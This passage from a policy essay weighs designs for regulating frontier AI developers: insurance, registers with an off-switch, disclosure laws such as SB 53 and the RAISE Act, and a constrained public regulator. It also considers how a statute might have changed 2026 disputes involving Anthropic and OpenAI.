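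Compulsory insurance would also let politicians put pressure on AI developers through their insurers, similar to the pressure on insurers alleged in the *Vullo* case. An official could close a company by persuading a few insurers to refuse it, without making any public decision about its models. A law could reduce this danger by guaranteeing every developer access to a shared insurance pool at a published price.

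### Registers and disclosure

Hadfield proposes a national register for frontier models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run and what dangers they knew of. They would not have to pass any test, so an official would only have to decide whether the form was complete and honest, which takes far less judgement than deciding whether a model is safe.

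Hadfield would also require commercial buyers to check that a model is registered, which makes her scheme much more powerful. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and sales would quickly stop. This "off-switch", as she calls it, could help in an emergency, although it would not stop someone who had already downloaded the model and ignored the law. If officials could suspend a registration on vague grounds, they would also have much the same leverage as they would with a licence.

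Officials can use even a routine registration rule against political opponents. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights group, for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. A judge barred the group from operating in Alabama and ordered it to hand over its membership lists. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that it did not have to hand over the lists, but it could not resume work in the state until 1964. A law creating an AI register should therefore limit the penalty for a late or faulty form to a modest fine and require only the information the regulator needs.

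California and New York require disclosure but don't give regulators the power to shut AI models down. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

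New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, now closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Developers must also file a statement about themselves and their owners with a new state office. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which was the most discretionary part of the bill.

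These laws give officials little power to delay a release, and they cannot prevent a catastrophe by themselves. An attorney general with political ambitions could still sue one company over a broken promise and ignore another's. Since developers write their own promises, they can best limit their legal risk by keeping those promises modest and vague. Requiring a minimum set of tests would reduce that problem.

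### Constraints on a public regulator

A public regulator may still be necessary for dangers that voluntary schemes and disclosure cannot stop. Mehta designs one for the models that companies use internally, borrowing from the rules that make banks hold more capital when they take more risk. Developers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government coordinator. Safety requirements would rise with a score for how much damage a model could do:

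Score = computing power × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of computing power, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 would score 40. A less friendly official might rate the same model's autonomy at 0.9 and reach at 0.6, raising the score to 54. A formula therefore limits discretion only if the inputs are hard to dispute. Mehta suggests published tables from which any trained evaluator would derive the same numbers.

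Mehta proposes a regulator but, unusually, also treats it as a threat. Officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' abilities, force companies to help intelligence agencies, demand secret access to their models or punish those that had lost political favour. A later government could also make a voluntary system compulsory. Mehta proposes several safeguards but accepts that they would only reduce the risk.

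**Published criteria** make unequal treatment easier to see. The regulator can publish which dangers it tests for and what results a model must achieve without revealing the test questions.

Deadlines for deciding whether a model can be sold are meant to stop officials from punishing a company by stalling. Lawmakers must also decide what happens when officials miss a deadline. Allowing the sale by default may let a dangerous model through when the regulator is understaffed, but blocking it until officials decide means they can still stall. One compromise is to make the regulator ask a judge for more time.

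**Limits on the use of data** would bar officials from using safety reports for purposes other than safety. Congress put strict limits on the use of tax records in 1976, after Nixon's abuses. In 2025 the IRS nonetheless gave immigration officers the addresses of tens of thousands of people, and a judge later found it had probably broken the law. Mehta's other suggestion, leaving model weights and users' data out of the reports, is more reliable because officials cannot misuse information they never receive.

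**Judicial review** lets a company challenge a decision, but a start-up may run out of money before the court rules. A law could require a hearing within days and put the burden of proof on the government.

**Boards with several members** create a record of disagreement, even though presidents can now probably dismiss their members. Mehta would add an oversight board with seats for AI companies and civil society. The companies could raise the alarm if officials abused their powers, but they could also use their seats to weaken the rules.

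**Sunset clauses** make a regulator's powers expire unless the legislature renews them. This gives Congress a regular chance to end an abusive regime without having to overcome a veto. But opponents of a useful regime, such as an AI company that wanted no regulation, could also end it by delaying one vote. In July 2023, for example, a federal programme that inspected anti-terrorism security at about 3,200 high-risk chemical plants lapsed after Senator Rand Paul, a libertarian-leaning Republican, blocked a quick renewal.

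The table compares the designs. The ratings are rough judgements, and careful drafting could improve several of them.

| Design | Knowledge the state needs | Risk of capture | Risk of politicisation | Ability to stop a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary private certification | Little | High if developers choose and pay the certifier | Fairly low | Weak, because a reckless developer can stay out |
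| Regulatory market | Enough to set and check outcomes | High, but lower with random assignment | Moderate | Good if the tests detect the danger |
| Compulsory insurance | Little for ordinary harm, much for catastrophes | Moderate, mainly through subsidies | Moderate, through pressure on insurers | Weak for losses too large to insure |
| Disclosure | Little | Fairly low | Fairly low | Weak, but it can give a warning |
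| Register with an off-switch | Enough to recognise an emergency | Moderate | High if the grounds are vague | Good for models on sale |
| Licensing with the constraints above | Much | Moderate to high | Moderate | Good if the tests detect the danger |

### What a statute would have changed in 2026

An AI safety statute would have done little for Anthropic in February, because the Department of War objected to the company's contract terms and a safety certificate would not have resolved that dispute. Congress could have helped more by limiting the 2018 procurement law to covert sabotage and requiring a hearing before the government excludes a supplier. Even then, the department could have stopped buying Claude and Trump could have attacked the company on social media.

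The June export restrictions are a better case for a statute. With published criteria, Anthropic could have known beforehand how resistant its safeguards had to be, and the government would have had to apply the same test to other developers. Officials had evidence that users could bypass the safeguards, so a sensible law might still have let them suspend the model, but it could have made the suspension expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Congress would also have had to stop officials from using export controls to avoid these limits.

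A statute would have changed the testing scheme most. Congress could have used one to require officials to publish the framework and put any refusal in writing. Reddy wrote in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government shaped the release of two leading models within a few weeks of Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ball wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that OpenAI appeared to have limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

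That would have given OpenAI a decision to challenge in court if it had wanted to release GPT-5.6 more widely. It might still have agreed to a private request from the government, because the government also buys its models and controls its exports.
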